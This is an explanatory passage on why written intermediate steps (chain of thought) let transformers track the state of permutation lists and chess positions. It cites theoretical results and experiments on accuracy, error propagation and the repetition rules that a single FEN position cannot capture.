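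Written reasoning also helps general models. Pleiss and colleagues scored each answer by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and gave illegal moves a fixed score of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 299 on scattered boards, so at most 30 per cent of its answers there could have been illegal. With minimal reasoning, at least 70 per cent were illegal. The improvement took an average of about 17,000 tokens on each scattered board, compared with 3,400 on a known opening.

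### Why writing out the state removes the depth limit

A model that receives only the moves can write out the position after every ply. In the first section's list of swaps, the arrangement after two swaps is C B E D A, and the last entry swaps places 2 and 4. The model needs only that arrangement and that entry to write the final arrangement, C D E B A, and a thousandth swap would take the same amount of work as this third one.

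A transformer runs through all its layers for every token it writes, so if it writes an intermediate result, the next run can start from that result and use all the layers again. Such text is called a chain of thought. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the S5 word problem by writing a number of tokens proportional to the list's length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that this many steps are enough to follow any finite automaton, which covers chess in two-square notation. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), one or two layers are enough to compose permutations this way.

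The proof by Li and colleagues is more general. It shows how a transformer can simulate any circuit by writing the output of one gate per token. At each step, attention fetches the next gate's two inputs, either from the original input or from the tokens already written, and the rest of the network combines them. A circuit with T gates takes about T tokens, however deep it is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, describes similar proofs in which the written tokens hold the state and memory of a simulated computer.

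For chess, the rule for writing a new position one square at a time is short:

`new(s) = empty if s is the origin; old(origin) if s is the destination; old(s) otherwise`

After the move a8a7, for example, the model writes "empty" for a8, copies the old contents of a8 to a7, and copies every other square unchanged. Castling, en passant and promotion need a fixed amount of extra work. Each square depends only on the latest move and the previous position, so a fixed number of layers is enough at any ply.

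Writing the full board after every ply of an eighty-ply game takes 5,120 tokens at one token per square, not counting the side to move and other flags. Writing only the piece letters described in the previous section takes 80 tokens, and the model can copy each letter from the last entry that touched the move's origin square.

A much shorter text would not help. If the model may write only log2 n tokens, choosing each from two symbols, it can write only n different texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written, so the writing adds at most a constant to the circuit's depth. Li and colleagues prove that a model limited to a logarithmic number of steps therefore cannot solve the S5 word problem, if TC0 and NC1 differ.

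They also prove a stricter limit for transformers that store every number at a fixed precision and round after each addition, as real hardware does. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in AC0, so they cannot solve the S5 word problem even if TC0 and NC1 are equal.

The content of what a model writes matters as well as the length. Li and colleagues use their theory to explain an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately. The dots gave the model more runs through the network, but they didn't record any intermediate results for later runs to use.

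### Models trained to write intermediate states

Written steps could also help by giving a model more to learn from. To separate this from the effect on depth, Li and colleagues trained some transformers on S5 lists to write the combined permutation after each entry, and these could read what they had written. Others learned from the same correct answers but produced the intermediate results as they read the list and could not read them back.

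Only the models that could read back their own steps solved the task well, and they needed very few layers. The others mostly scored around 20 per cent, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Like these weaker models, the transformers that Walker and Lyons trained on chess could not read back one reported position to produce the next.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) repeats the comparison with small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 items. With written steps, the models solved lists of every length tested, for both A5 and S5. Without them, accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length, even when training included the correct result after every item. Deeper models handled longer lists before failing.

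When the researchers erased the written steps at test time, accuracy fell to chance, even for groups whose word problems a transformer can solve without writing anything. A model trained to write its steps had evidently come to rely on them.

Schultz and colleagues' chess model chooses moves, and it can also take a position and a move and write the next position. Each square has its own token, always in the same place in the text, so the model can copy a square without counting through runs of empty squares, as FEN would require. The new position was entirely correct 100.0 per cent of the time (to the nearest tenth) on positions from puzzles and 99.6 per cent of the time on randomly generated boards.

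These figures are for single updates. By the calculation used earlier for general language models, 99.6 per cent per update would give a correct final position in 73 per cent of 80-ply games and 30 per cent of 300-ply games. Ordinary games look more like the puzzles than the random boards. An accuracy that rounds to 100.0 per cent is at least 99.95, which would give a correct position in at least 86 per cent of 300-ply games. These are estimates, because Schultz and colleagues did not test chains of that length.

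### How one wrong position spreads

One wrong position makes the later ones wrong too, as in the forged chain in the previous section. If a model reading two-square notation writes a queen on a8 where the rook should be, it will move the queen to a7 when it reads a8a7.

Full notation lets a model correct some errors in its record of the board. If the record of a8 is wrong, the R in Ra8-a7 still shows that a rook moved. A model that uses the letter puts a rook on a7 and clears a8, which removes the error. An error on a square that no later move touches would remain.

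A program could stop the error from spreading by testing each link and asking the model to try again when one fails. This would be of little use for chess alone, because a program that can test a link can also make the move itself.

Schultz and colleagues' model searched for good moves without relying on a chess program. It wrote the position that each candidate move would lead to, then the positions after those, and so on. A simple program discarded any output in the wrong format but did not check whether each position followed from the one before. A board with a misplaced knight would have passed, but in a search such an error affects only the lines of play that continue from that board. With 2,000 simulated lines per move, searching raised the model's estimated rating from 2,923 to 3,209.

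In another version, the model wrote the whole search in a single response, including the positions. The tree of moves had the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 tests. That figure does not measure how many of the positions were correct.

### What a single position cannot show

Giving a model only the current position creates the opposite problem, because some rules depend on earlier positions. Here are two ways to play eight plies with the knights and return to the starting position:

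| Game | Moves | Times the starting position has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| A | g1f3 g8f6 f3g1 f6g8 g1f3 g8f6 f3g1 f6g8 | 3 |
| B | g1f3 g8f6 f3d4 f6d5 d4f3 d5f6 f3g1 f6g8 | 2 |

Both games now have exactly the same FEN line, counters included:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 8 5`

White may claim a draw in game A but not in game B. If the players repeat the same eight plies, the FEN lines match again at ply 16. By then the starting position has occurred five times in game A, so that game is over under tournament rules. It has occurred only three times in game B, so White may play on. No model that reads only the FEN line can correctly judge whether White may still move in both games.

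The count of plies since the last capture or pawn move helps a little in detecting threefold repetition. A position takes at least four plies to recur, so a count below eight rules out a third occurrence, but a count of eight or more does not establish one.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 270-million-parameter transformer that chose moves from a FEN line and played at grandmaster level against people online. Because it saw only the FEN line, it could not tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time. The researchers added a program that checked the game's history and set the predicted winning chance of any such move to 50 per cent, the value of a draw. This stopped the model from repeating a winning position by accident, but it still could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

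Without the game history, the model also had no record of which plan it had been following. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it could switch plans from one move to the next. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. The longer a won game continues, the more chances there are for a mistake or a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had the chess engine Stockfish choose the move when several seemed certain to win.

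The models in *LLM CHESS* could not see earlier positions either, but repetition ended at most 2.4 per cent of any model's games, presumably because an opponent that moves at random rarely moves a piece back and forth. A model that writes out the position after every ply can look back through its own text for repeated positions.
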